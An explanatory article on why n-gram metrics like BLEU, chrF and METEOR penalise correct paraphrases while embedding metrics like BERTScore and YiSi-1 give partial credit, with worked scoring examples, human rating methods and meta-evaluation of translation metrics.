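# Why n-gram overlap metrics and neural metrics disagree about correct paraphrases, and how to judge alternative correct translations

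## What is an alternative correct translation, and how are translations scored?

Machine translation evaluation measures how well a computer system translates from one human language into another. It usually involves three texts. The source is the text to translate. The hypothesis is the translation being assessed, normally a system's output. The reference is another translation of the same source, traditionally by a professional translator, used for comparison. People can rate a hypothesis by reading it beside the source, but this is slow and expensive, so developers rely on automatic metrics, which are programs that give each hypothesis a numerical score. Many metrics compute this score by comparing the hypothesis with a single reference.

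A source sentence has many correct translations. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (Bawden, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the reference "This did not bother anybody" and two system outputs, both adequate. "This didn't bother anybody" is almost identical to the reference, while "Nobody was bothered by this" shares only the word "this" with it, ignoring capitalization. The second output is an alternative correct translation, meaning that it conveys the source accurately and reads acceptably but is worded differently from the reference. Metrics that count shared words score it very differently from metrics that compare meanings.

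### How many correct translations a sentence has

Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, tried to write down every correct translation of a sentence. Their annotators started with small phrases and combined them into larger ones. For the Spanish "el primer ministro italiano Silvio Berlusconi", an annotator first typed the English equivalents of "primer ministro" (prime minister, prime-minister, PM, premier, head of government), then those of "Silvio Berlusconi" (the full name or the surname alone). The annotator then entered ways of joining the pieces, such as "the Italian [prime minister]" or "the [prime minister] of Italy", in arrangements that varied the order of name and title and the use of a comma. The software stored each set of equivalents as a reusable card and expanded all the combinations. Five titles, two phrasings, two names and three arrangements give 60 renderings of this six-word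 phrase.

The number of possible translations multiplies in the same way for whole sentences. The annotators covered 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words. A single annotator's network contained a median of 1.5 million English translations per Arabic sentence and 5.2 million per Chinese sentence. When Dreyer and Marcu merged all the annotators' networks phrase by phrase, so that one person's subject could combine with another's verb, the medians rose to 210 billion and 850 billion.

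These counts overstate the variety a reader would notice, because they treat two strings as distinct even if the only difference is a hyphen in "prime-minister". Some of the strings are also bad English. Dreyer and Marcu showed three English speakers the network path closest to each of 1,836 human and machine translations. At least one of the three called the path grammatical in 90% of cases, which is a lenient test.

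Even with hundreds of billions of listed translations, the networks did not reliably include the next one a competent translator wrote. When Dreyer and Marcu checked them against independently produced human translations, the nearest string in the network differed by an average of 19% of its words for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of the mismatches were trivial, such as an optional "the" or "of", "this" for "that", or a variant spelling. The rest involved words that are interchangeable only in a particular context, such as "with" and "and".

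Dreyer and Marcu also used the networks to define a metric, HyTER. It is the smallest number of word edits that turns a hypothesis into some string in the network, divided by that string's length, so a hypothesis already in the network scores zero. Human translations from Arabic averaged about 18 on a 100-point scale and machine translations about 34. The obstacle was annotation time. An annotator needed two hours or more per sentence, and Dreyer and Marcu recommended two or three annotators, for a total of 4 to 7.5 hours per sentence. A test set of a thousand sentences would take at least 4,000 hours.

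### How two correct translations differ

The differences come in a few recurring kinds, from a swapped word to a rebuilt sentence.

| What changes | One correct version | Another |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | They reached an agreement. | They reached a deal. |
| Inflection | It began to rain. | It began raining. |
| Word order | The court ruled yesterday. | Yesterday the court ruled. |
| Active or passive | This did not bother anybody. | Nobody was bothered by this. |
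| Sentence structure | The bridge was shut, so they took the ferry. | They took the ferry because the bridge was shut. |
| Idiom or plain wording | The car cost an arm and a leg. | The car was extremely expensive. |
| Detail left implicit or spelled out | Downing Street declined to comment. | The British prime minister's office declined to comment. |

Real rewordings combine these kinds of change. Bawden and colleagues asked two native speakers to paraphrase references as differently as they could without altering the meaning. One of their paraphrases of "Now they have come to an agreement" was "An agreement has now been made", which changes the voice, the verb and the word order. It also drops "they", which is a small omission unless the surrounding text makes clear who agreed.

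The last two rows of the table are the most open to dispute, because plain wording loses the colour of an idiom and spelling out "Downing Street" adds words that the source lacks. Whether such a choice is correct depends on what the translation is for. In the General MT task of WMT (2026), the annual Conference on Machine Translation, test texts come with instructions on matters such as formality and terminology, and failing to follow them counts as a translation error. If the glossary prescribes "agreement", then "deal" is no longer a correct alternative.

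### A paraphrase of the reference and a correct translation of the source

Meaning the same as the reference and translating the source correctly are different properties, though they coincide when the reference is right and the source has only one reading.

When the reference is wrong, a good paraphrase of it can be a bad translation. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, use the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") and the faulty translation "I don't speak Spanish!" If the faulty translation were the reference, "I can't speak Spanish" would be a good paraphrase of it but a bad translation of the Italian, and the correct translation, "We don't speak Italian", would be a poor paraphrase.

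References do contain errors, although usually milder ones. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) included a professional human translation among the outputs of nine systems in a human evaluation of English-to-Japanese translation. When raters saw three translations on screen at once, they gave the human translation 81.3 out of 100, behind two of the systems, which scored 83.2 and 82.6. The guidelines described translations scoring 65 to 80 as good but in need of light proofreading.

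Machine-made references can be much worse. In *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) built pseudo-references, which are machine translations that stand in for human ones, for ten language pairs at WMT 2026 that had no human reference. Their first automatic selection used metric scores to choose one translation for each of 3,277 documents across 16 language pairs. A separate language detector then labelled 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language, a problem the metrics had missed. Nine were false alarms, but most of the rest were fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the target was Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. Kanojia and colleagues removed the wrong-language translations before release, but human raters still scored some of the finished references up to 17 points below the best competing systems.

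A correct translation can also fail to be a paraphrase of the reference when neither contains an error. The Spanish "Su hermana llegó ayer" can mean that his, her, their or your sister arrived yesterday. If the reference reads "His sister arrived yesterday", then "Her sister arrived yesterday" is an equally good translation of the isolated sentence, but it is not a paraphrase of the reference because it makes a claim about a different person. Only the wider document can show which is right, and sometimes it doesn't. Dreyer and Marcu point to something similar in Chinese, which they describe as much more under-specified than Arabic or English, to explain why independent translations from Chinese lay further from their networks.

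The HyTER counts mix translations of the source with rewordings of a single translation. Some annotators were native speakers of Arabic or Chinese and worked from the source, while others were native English speakers and worked from one good English translation. For Arabic, the median network had 140 million strings when built by English speakers and 770,000 when built by Arabic speakers. For Chinese, the medians were 170 million and 100,000. Much of the "space of translations" therefore consists of rewordings of one translation, which would tend to resolve ambiguities in the source the same way that translation did.

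The distinction also matters when interpreting experiments. Bawden and colleagues had five annotators rate, from 0 to 100, how well each of their paraphrases kept the meaning of the reference. Human paraphrases averaged 95.2 and automatic ones between 85.0 and 91.7. The ratings did not take the source into account, so a faithful paraphrase of a mistranslated reference would have scored just as well.

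### The automatic metrics

N-gram metrics score a translation by the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words or characters, that it shares with a reference translation. BLEU, the best known, measures what share of the translation's word n-grams also occur in the reference and penalises translations that are too short. spBLEU does the same with fragments of words, and chrF compares runs of characters.

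Embedding metrics, such as BERTScore and YiSi-1, replace exact matching with similarity. A pretrained language model turns each word, in its context, into a vector (a list of numbers), and the metric pairs up words whose vectors are close together. These metrics are not trained on human ratings of translations.

Trained metrics learn from human ratings. COMET-22, for instance, is a neural network that takes the source, the hypothesis and the reference and predicts the score a person would give. MetricX-25 is a version of Google's Gemma 3 language model tuned on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023.

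LLM judges are general-purpose large language models prompted to rate a translation. The organisers of the 2025 WMT metrics task ran twelve, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, with a standard prompt and no examples.

Embedding metrics, trained metrics and LLM judges are together called neural metrics. They also differ in whether they use a reference. Reference-free metrics, also called quality estimation, use only the source and the hypothesis. CometKiwi is a trained example, and all twelve of the LLM judges in 2025 were reference-free. A reference-free metric cannot penalise a hypothesis for departing from a reference, though it can still score some wordings higher than others for other reasons.

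### The human ratings

Researchers judge metrics by how well they agree with human ratings, so the rating method matters. In the simplest method, Direct Assessment, raters give each translation one number. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), expert annotators mark each stretch of text that contains an error, label the error's type (such as fluency or punctuation) and grade its severity. Generally a minor error subtracts one point and a major error five, so a translation with two minor errors and one major error scores −7. A correct rewording loses no points because there is no error to mark.

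Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a cheaper compromise. Annotators mark error spans as minor or major without classifying them, then score the whole translation from 0 to 100. The 2025 WMT evaluation guidance described 0 as broken, 33 as flawed, 66 as good and 100 as perfect. *Error Span Annotation* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, reports that annotators agreed more closely with one another and with their own earlier ratings than under MQM, and worked 32% faster. Scores computed from the marked spans alone were worse than the annotators' final scores.

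Zouhar and colleagues then proposed contrastive ESA, in which the annotator sees several translations of the same document side by side. Showing three at a time cut the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. Two professional translators scoring the same translation still differed by 17 points on average, compared with 20 when they saw translations one at a time, so a disagreement of a few points between a metric and one annotator means very little. The metrics task of WMT (2026) uses contrastive ESA scores, with three outputs on screen, as its gold standard.

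### Checking metrics against people

Meta-evaluation measures how well a metric agrees with human ratings, at two levels. A segment-level score covers a single passage, which was one sentence in WMT data up to 2024 and has been a longer unit of several sentences since then. A system-level score covers a translation system's output on a full test set. According to IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a similar competition for speech translation, the segment level tests whether a metric can pick the best translation of a given source, and the system level tests whether it can rank the competing systems.

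Pairwise accuracy is the easiest measure to follow. Take three invented systems:

| System | Average human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83 | 0.78 |
| B | 81 | 0.80 |
| C | 66 | 0.69 |

Three systems, A, B and C, form three pairs. People and the metric both rank A and B above C, but people rank A above B, while the metric ranks B above A. The metric gets two of the three pairs right, a pairwise accuracy of 67%, where guessing would average 50%.

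The measure ignores the size of the gaps. Human raters scored A and B only two points apart, which could easily be noise, yet ranking them in the wrong order is penalized as much as confusing A with C. WMT has therefore moved to soft pairwise accuracy, which uses statistical tests to estimate how certain each difference is in the human scores and in the metric's scores, and rewards a metric when the two certainties match. Lavie and colleagues computed both versions on the 2025 data and found that both ranked the metrics in much the same order.

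At the segment level, WMT compares pairs in a similar way, but only between translations of the same passage, so a metric can't score higher by detecting which passages are hard. In 2025, the organisers collected human ratings only for the half of the passages on which the systems' outputs differed most, measured by chrF, so the ratings come from the passages where alternative wordings are most common.

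A metric can score single passages badly and still rank systems well if its mistakes are random, because they largely cancel out over a test set. A penalty for rewording does not cancel out. If system A in the table translates more freely than system B, a metric that counts shared words will tend to mark A down on passage after passage, and the full bias will remain in the average.

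## Why do n-gram metrics mark down a correct rewording?

N-gram metrics don't account for meaning, so they penalize a synonym as much as a mistake if neither is in the reference. BLEU increases the penalty because it counts runs of up to four words as well as single words, and one unexpected word prevents a match for every run that contains it.

### How BLEU turns matches into a score

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM set out the metric in *BLEU* (2002). BLEU calculates the share of matching n-grams, called the n-gram precision pₙ, separately for each n from 1 to 4.

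A hypothesis earns credit for an n-gram only as many times as the reference contains it, a rule called clipping. In an example from Papineni and colleagues, the hypothesis is the word "the" repeated seven times, and the reference is "The cat is on the mat". Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the reference, so the precision without clipping is 7/7. The reference contains "the" only twice, so clipping lowers the precision to 2/7. With several references, the limit is the highest count in any one of them.

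Precision alone would reward very short output, since the hypothesis "of the" gets full marks against any reference that contains the phrase. The usual remedy is recall, the share of the reference that the hypothesis covers, but recall is awkward with several references. If three translators write "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", a good hypothesis should not have to include all three adverbs. BLEU uses a brevity penalty (BP) instead. If c is the length of the hypothesis and r the length of the reference, then:

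BP = 1 if c > r, and otherwise BP = e^(1 − r/c)

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The fourth root of the product is the geometric mean of the four precisions. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

BLEU uses a geometric mean, which is zero if any of its terms is zero, so a hypothesis without a single matching 4-gram scores 0 however many of its words match. *BLEU Score*, a documentation page for the Python language toolkit NLTK, gives an example. Papineni and colleagues expected such zeros to be extremely rare because BLEU adds up the counts across the whole test set before dividing. They are common when scoring single sentences, so most software offers smoothing, which replaces a zero with a small positive number.

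Researchers now usually compute BLEU with sacreBLEU, which Post (2018) released in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* because BLEU scores depend on the settings used. Different common ways of splitting text into words had changed the score of the same output by up to 1.8 points. sacreBLEU uses exponential smoothing by default. In its *bleu.py*, the first n-gram order without a match gets a precision of 1/(2 × total), the next gets 1/(4 × total), and so on, where the total is the number of n-grams of that order in the hypothesis.

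### A correct rewording against a wrong translation

Suppose the reference is "The committee postponed the vote until next week", and two systems produce:

- A: "The panel put off the ballot until next week"
- B: "The committee postponed the vote until last week"

A is a correct rewording. B gets the date wrong, and in a way that makes no sense, since nobody can postpone a vote until a week that has already passed. The counts are:

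| | A (correct) | B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 5/9 | 7/8 |
| Bigrams | 2/8 | 5/7 |
| Trigrams | 1/7 | 4/6 |
| 4-grams | 0/6 | 3/5 |
| BLEU with exponential smoothing | 20 | 71 |
| BLEU without smoothing | 0 | 71 |

A's five matching words are "The", "the", "until", "next" and "week". Its matching bigrams are "until next" and "next week", its only matching trigram is "until next week", and it has no matching 4-gram. Smoothing replaces the 4-gram precision of 0/6 with 1/12, and the fourth root of 5/9 × 2/8 × 1/7 × 1/12 is 0.20. For B, the product of the four fractions is 0.25 and its fourth root is 0.71. Neither hypothesis is shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty is 1 for both.

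A gets its 20 points only because of the smoothing rule. A different rule would give a different score, which is one reason to distrust BLEU on single sentences, even as a rough guide.

### What one different word costs

A word in the middle of a sentence belongs to one unigram, two bigrams, three trigrams and four 4-grams. If a translator replaces it, all ten stop matching. In general, replacing one word breaks up to n n-grams of each order n. It breaks fewer near the start or end of a sentence, because fewer n-grams there contain the word. B's wrong word, "last", is the seventh of eight, so it breaks only one unigram, two bigrams, two trigrams and two 4-grams.

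A changed word's position therefore affects the score more than its meaning does. "The committee postponed the ballot until next week" differs from the reference only by a synonym, "ballot". As the fifth word, it appears in ten n-grams, none of which match the reference. The precisions fall to 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5, and the score is 50. The sentence with the wrong week scores 21 points higher.

Spacing matters too. A block of k adjacent substitutions in mid-sentence breaks n + k − 1 n-grams of order n, because many of the broken runs overlap. If the same k substitutions stand at least four words apart, they break k × n. For a 20-word hypothesis against a 20-word reference, the difference is considerable:

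| Words replaced | Share of words matching | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Two, side by side | 18/20 | 80 |
| Two, far apart | 18/20 | 71 |
| Five, side by side | 15/20 | 64 |
| Five, every fourth word | 15/20 | 24 (0 without smoothing) |

In the last row no 4-gram matches, although three quarters of the words are identical to the reference. Paraphrasing tends to produce this pattern because it changes words throughout the sentence. An error such as a wrong name or number is usually confined to one place, which leaves long matching runs on either side.

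The brevity penalty also lowers the scores of concise translations. If a system's output is consistently 10% shorter than the references, the penalty cuts its score by 10.5%, even if every word in the output matches.

### Why counting characters helps with inflection only

chrF, which Maja Popović introduced in 2015, calculates precision and recall for each length of character run, averages each of them over the lengths, and combines the averages P and R in an F-score:

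chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The factor β sets how much more recall weighs than precision. By default, sacreBLEU counts runs of one to six characters, excludes spaces and sets β to 2, which makes the formula 5PR / (4P + R).

Machine Translate, a reference site on machine translation, notes that matching characters helps to recognise different forms of one word, and that word n-grams are a particular problem in languages with rich morphology. If the reference is the single word "postponed" and the hypothesis is "postpones", BLEU counts no match, but eight of the nine letters and most of the longer character runs match, giving a chrF of 83. "Delayed" is a much better substitute for "postponed", but it shares only an "e", a "d" and the run "ed", so its chrF is 6.

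For the committee sentences, chrF gives A 38 and B 85. Both scores are higher than under BLEU, but the gap between them is almost the same as under BLEU. A's score is partly accidental, because 27 of its 36 letters match letters in the reference, mostly because "e" and "t" are so common in English. All of its matching runs of four or more characters come from "until next week".

### How METEOR tried to recognise synonyms

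*METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) addresses the synonym problem directly. It pairs each word of the hypothesis with at most one word of the reference. It first pairs identical words, then leftover words with the same stem, such as "computers" and "computer", and finally leftover words that share an entry in WordNet, a database of English synonyms. If several pairings are possible, METEOR keeps the one with the most pairs and, among equals, the one with the fewest crossings between pairs.

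From the pairs, METEOR computes precision P and recall R over single words, and combines them with most of the weight on recall. It then deducts a penalty for scrambled order. The penalty depends on the number of chunks, which are stretches of paired words that run in the same order, without gaps, in both sentences:

Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P)

Penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / pairs)³

Score = Fmean × (1 − Penalty)

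METEOR penalizes a change of word order much less than BLEU does. "Yesterday the court ruled" and "The court ruled yesterday" share all four words in two chunks, so the METEOR score is 0.94. BLEU, ignoring capitals, gives 64 out of 100 with smoothing and 0 without.

Synonyms are harder to match. If METEOR pairs only identical words, A scores 0.55 and B 0.86. If WordNet also lists "panel" as a synonym for "committee" and "ballot" for "vote", A's score rises to 0.85, still slightly below B, the wrong translation. The remaining loss comes from "put off", because METEOR can't pair two words with one. A change of construction lowers the score more. Against "This did not bother anybody", the correct "Nobody was bothered by this" has only two of its five words paired, even with stemming, and they come in the wrong order, so it scores 0.20.

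The gain from synonyms was small on real data. Banerjee and Lavie measured how well sentence scores correlated with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For translation from Arabic, the correlation was 0.312 when only identical words matched, 0.329 with stems added and 0.347 with synonyms added as well. For Chinese, the figures were 0.293, 0.318 and 0.331. Favoring recall over precision helped more, since recall alone reached 0.334 on the Arabic data and precision alone 0.287. They called the WordNet step a "poor-man's synonymy detection algorithm" because it accepts two words if any sense of one shares an entry with any sense of the other, even if the sentence doesn't use those senses.

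A later version could match whole phrases. In *Meteor Universal*, Denkowski and Lavie (2014) built tables of paraphrases automatically from the bilingual texts used to train translation systems. If "postponed" (e₁) and "put off" (e₂) both translate the same foreign phrase f, they probably mean the same thing. The probability that e₂ is a paraphrase of e₁ is the sum, over every such f, of the probability that e₁ translates to f times the probability that f translates to e₂. They dropped pairs with a total probability below 0.01, and pairs that contained punctuation or consisted entirely of very common words.

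Their scoring formula also gives each kind of match its own weight. In English, an identical word counts 1, a synonym 0.8, and a shared stem or a paraphrase 0.6. They tuned the weights to agree with human rankings, and the lower weights probably reflect how unreliable the tables are. Even a rewording the metric can match therefore scores lower than identical wording.

I scored the committee sentences with those English weights and with "the" as the only common function word. If the resources contain all three equivalences, A, the correct translation, scores 0.53 and B scores 0.45. If "put off" is missing from the paraphrase table, A falls to 0.41 and ranks below B again, so one missing entry is enough to reverse the ranking.

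Denkowski and Lavie's metric still did much better than BLEU. For Russian, which they had not used in tuning, its agreement with human rankings of sentences was 0.128, against 0.068 for BLEU (on Kendall's τ, where 0 means no association). But WordNet was available for very few languages, and their parameter tables give a synonym weight only for English. A table of short phrases also does little to help when someone has completely rewritten a sentence.

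### Thousands of word orders, one score

BLEU is also too lenient, for the same reason that it is too strict. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) points out that the metric checks which n-grams match but not where they appear. Cutting a hypothesis wherever a bigram fails to match and shuffling the pieces therefore loses no matches. A hypothesis of k words with b matching bigrams splits into k − b pieces, which can be arranged in (k − b)! orders.

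Their example is a machine translation that begins "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane". It has 18 words, counting punctuation marks, and 10 of its bigrams match at least one of four references. Splitting it at the bigrams that don't match gives eight pieces, which can be arranged in 8! (40,320) orders. One of these begins "which will he was, when taken" and has the same BLEU score as the original. The number of orders exceeded 10⁷³ for some sentences from the system that BLEU ranked second in a 2005 evaluation.

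Callison-Burch and colleagues noted that the closer a hypothesis is to a reference, the fewer ways its words can be reordered without lowering its BLEU score. A better translation that is no closer to the reference can still be reordered as freely. Rewording A has nine words and two matching bigrams, so it shares its score with at least 7! = 5,040 orderings of its words, including "off ballot the put until next week panel The". The same calculation gives only 3! = 6 for the wrong translation B. BLEU therefore hardly distinguishes a correct translation in different words from a scrambled one.

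Substituting words allows even more variation at the same score. In the American plane example, "when" and "taken" appear in none of the references, so they add nothing to the score, and Callison-Burch and colleagues observed that replacing them with "black" and "helicopters" would not change it. Every word also has the same weight, so leaving out a name lowers the score no more than leaving out an article.

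A higher BLEU score therefore does not guarantee a better translation. Among thousands of strings with the same score, some are much worse than others, so a system could move from a good one to a bad one while gaining a few matches. A translation can also be better without scoring higher. Callison-Burch and colleagues show this with two translations of an Arabic sentence about Iran's foreign minister, Kharazi, boycotting a conference. The first was garbled and did not convey the boycott. It matched 27 words, 20 bigrams, 15 trigrams and 10 4-grams, and two judges rated its adequacy 3 and 2 out of 5. The second had nearly the same counts (24, 19, 15 and 12) but was rated 5 and 4. It used "will not attend" where the reference had "would boycott", and "interfering" where the reference had "meddling".

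No reasonable system produces the shuffled sentences, so they show that BLEU could go wrong but not how often it does. Callison-Burch and colleagues also reported cases in which human judges contradicted BLEU's ranking of real systems, so they advised against using it to compare systems of very different design. They still thought it suitable for tracking changes to a single system.

### Do the penalties average out over a test set?

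Papineni and colleagues knew that BLEU misjudges single sentences. They gave the example of a system that writes "East Asian economy" when every reference has "economy of East Asia". They argued that BLEU only needs to agree with human judgments on average over a test set. All systems are scored against the same references, and if several translators with different styles wrote them, such mismatches should cancel out when comparing systems.

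Using several references helps n-gram metrics credit a correct rewording. In an example from Papineni and colleagues, 17 words of an 18-word hypothesis about the army obeying the party match at least one of three references, but only ten would match the third reference alone. They also tested single references, choosing one of four at random for each of 40 news stories, and their five systems ranked in the same order as before. They concluded that one reference per sentence could be enough in a large test set, as long as the references did not all come from the same translator. Post later found that most evaluations used only one reference, and that adding a second raised one English–Finnish system's score from 22.04 to 25.25.

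The defence works for random mismatches. Suppose a system's score on a sentence is its quality, minus an average penalty s for wording that departs from the references, plus noise. Over N sentences, the gap between systems 1 and 2 is approximately:

(quality₁ − quality₂) − (s₁ − s₂) + noise of order 1/√N

If the noise is 20 points per sentence, averaging over 1,000 sentences shrinks it to about 0.6 points, but the term s₁ − s₂ does not shrink. If one system reproduces every reference exactly and another makes one correct substitution in the middle of each 20-word sentence, the first scores 100 and the second 86, whether the test set has ten sentences or ten thousand. A larger test set therefore makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong conclusion that the second system is worse.

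Varied references would remove this term only if the system's style were somewhere in the middle of the translators' styles. A system that translates more freely than all the translators gains nothing from the variety.

There is a hint of the problem in the original BLEU experiment, where two of the five "systems" were human translators from Chinese, one a native speaker of English and the other a native speaker of neither language. BLEU scored them 0.257 and 0.193 against two references, a wider gap than between the best and worst machines (0.093 and 0.053). The gap was very stable across blocks of 25 sentences, which made it highly statistically significant, yet ten judges who knew Chinese could not reliably tell the two translators' quality apart. Ten English speakers, who rated only how the sentences read, did put the non-native speaker slightly lower, so some of the gap reflects fluency.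 Across all five systems, BLEU still correlated at 0.96 with the judges who knew Chinese, because most of the differences were between weak machines and competent humans.

The method of averaging also affects how well n-gram metrics agree with human ratings. Standard BLEU adds up the matches in all sentences and divides once, so a 40-word sentence has about four times the weight of a 10-word one. Another method is to score each sentence and take the plain mean. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2025) compared the two on WMT 2023 data in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements than Corpus-level*. On three language pairs with human MQM ratings, taking the plain mean raised BLEU's correlation with those ratings from 0.425 to 0.776, and chrF's from 0.392 to 0.806. They recommended abandoning corpus-level scores altogether.

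The size of the gain is doubtful. Cavalin and colleagues also calculated corpus-level BLEU on 1,000 random resamples of each test set. Resampling should barely change the average, but the resampled scores averaged 0.43 and the ordinary corpus-level scores 0.29. The ordinary scores for full test sets also agreed with the resampled scores about as poorly as single-passage scores did. A fault in how the ordinary scores were calculated seems a likelier explanation than anything inherent in adding up counts.

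The resampled scores are also corpus-level scores, and they make a fairer comparison. On the MQM data, their correlation with human judgments was 0.762 for BLEU and 0.804 for chrF, almost as high as for the plain means. On eight language pairs with Direct Assessment ratings, the resampled scores were again close to the plain means for chrF (0.793 against 0.802) but much worse for BLEU (0.456 against 0.729). The plain mean may therefore be the safer choice for BLEU, but it averages the same sentence scores, in which A has 20 and B has 71. On the MQM data, BERTScore reached a correlation of 0.855.

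## How do embedding metrics give credit for words that do not match?

An embedding metric uses a language model that gives similar vectors to words people use in similar ways, so a hypothesis word can get partial credit if its vector is close to a reference word's, even if the words share no letters. Some words with different meanings, such as "next" and "last", also have similar vectors.

### How a word becomes a vector

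*Embeddings*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's (2025) textbook, starts with the word "ongchoi". A reader who has never seen the word but reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice can guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" appear in the same contexts. This guess relies on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings.

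The simplest way to turn this into numbers is to count each word's neighbours in a large body of text. Jurafsky and Martin give these counts from Wikipedia:

| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1,670 | 1,683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |

Each row is a vector. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors v and w is the cosine of the angle between them:

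cos(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …) / (length of v × length of w)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. On these five columns, "cherry" and "strawberry" have a cosine of 0.97, while "cherry" and "digital" have a cosine of 0.02.

A single vector per word can't distinguish the bank that holds investments from the bank of a river. Contextual embeddings solve this by giving a word a new vector in each sentence. BERT, the Google model that BERTScore is named after, learns them from a gap-filling task (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Masked Language Models*). The training program picks 15% of the words, blanks out most of them, and adjusts the model to guess the originals from the text on both sides. The basic version of BERT has 12 layers, and in each layer every word's vector takes in information from the rest of the sentence.

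"Committee", "panel" and "board" all fit the gap in "The ___ postponed the vote", so a model that predicts missing words well will tend to give them similar vectors.

### BERTScore, step by step

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, run the reference and the hypothesis through the model separately and compute the cosine between every reference word and every hypothesis word. (The model splits rare words into fragments, and the comparison is really between fragments, but whole words are easier to follow.) Each word then takes its highest cosine with any word in the other sentence, a procedure called greedy matching:

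- Recall R is the average of these best cosines over the words of the reference.
- Precision P is the average over the words of the hypothesis.
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table below compares part of the committee example, "committee postponed the vote", with the correct rewording A, "panel put off the ballot". The values are invented for illustration.

| | panel | put | off | the | ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
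| **committee** | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| **postponed** | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| **the** | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| **vote** | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.85 |

The highest values in the rows are 0.82, 0.74, 0.95 and 0.85, which average to a recall of 0.84. The highest values in the columns average 0.81, which is the precision, and F1 is 0.83. "Panel" scores 0.82 for matching "committee", while BLEU gives it no credit. "Put" and "off" can both match "postponed" because greedy matching, unlike METEOR, allows several words to match the same word.

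Even "the" scores only 0.95 when matched with itself, because its vector depends on the sentence around it. An exact match still scores higher than a synonym. Suppose the first "The" also scores 0.95 and the words of "until next week" score 0.97 each. Sentence A then has an F1 of 0.89, and replacing "panel" with the exact match "committee", which scores 0.95, would raise it to 0.91.

Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 German-to-English translations from most to least similar to their references, using human ratings, BERTScore and BLEU. For the reference "Hewlett-Packard to cut up to 30,000 jobs", one system wrote "Hewlett-Packard will reduce jobs up to 30.000". This output ranked 119th by human ratings, 39th by BERTScore and 441st by BLEU. BERTScore gives less credit when the wording changes more. "In fact, several variables play a role" is a good translation whose reference reads "There are,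 indeed, multiple variables at play". It ranked 30th by human ratings but 446th by BERTScore, not far above its BLEU rank of 552nd. Few of its words have a close substitute in the reference.

BERTScore can also weight words by rarity, using inverse document frequency (idf). A word's weight is −log of the share of reference sentences that contain it, so a word in every sentence has a weight of 0 and a word in one sentence out of 1,000 has a weight of 6.9. Zhang and colleagues found that idf weighting sometimes helped a little in translation and sometimes didn't help, and they left it out of their main experiments. The weighting rewards getting the subject matter right, but it also reduces the penalty for errors in common words such as "next", "last" and "not".

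### What YiSi-1 does differently

YiSi-1, described in *YiSi* (Lo, 2019), also takes the highest cosine for each unit, but it always applies idf weights, and its formula gives some weight even to a word that occurs in every reference sentence. It can also match runs of n words instead of single words, adding up the similarities position by position within each run, so local word order directly affects the score.

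It combines precision and recall as

YiSi-1 = PR / (0.7P + 0.3R)

which puts more weight on recall and so penalises omissions more. A hypothesis with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 would get 0.64 under F1 but 0.58 under this formula.

YiSi-1 can also compare who did what to whom, if software that labels these roles is available for the language. Lo gave this part a weight of 0.1, and it barely changed the agreement with human ratings of single sentences (for German to English, Kendall's τ was 0.543 with it and 0.544 without it).

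The type of vector mattered more. Lo replaced the fixed word vectors in the 2018 version of YiSi-1 with contextual ones from BERT. Compared with the 2018 results that Zhang and colleagues list, agreement with human ratings of sentences rose on 13 of 14 language pairs, for example from 0.488 to 0.544 for German to English. BERTScore reached 0.550 on the same data, so the two metrics perform very similarly despite their different formulas.

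### Why similar use is not the same meaning

Jurafsky and Martin define synonyms as words that can replace each other in any sentence without changing the conditions under which it is true. Gap-filling requires only that both words could plausibly appear in the same place. "Cherry" and "strawberry" meet that requirement, but a translation that turns a cherry pie into a strawberry pie is wrong.

Embeddings are particularly bad at separating opposites, because people say the same kinds of things about hot and cold drinks or about good and bad news. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) gives the example of "formal", for which vector models retrieve both "conventional" and "informal" as related words. According to *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), antonyms and members of one category, such as "cat" and "dog", can look as similar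 as true synonyms, and the problem persists in newer contextual models. In *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), Saadany and Orăsan changed "the best" pizza to "the worst" in a restaurant review, and the BERTScore was still 0.86.

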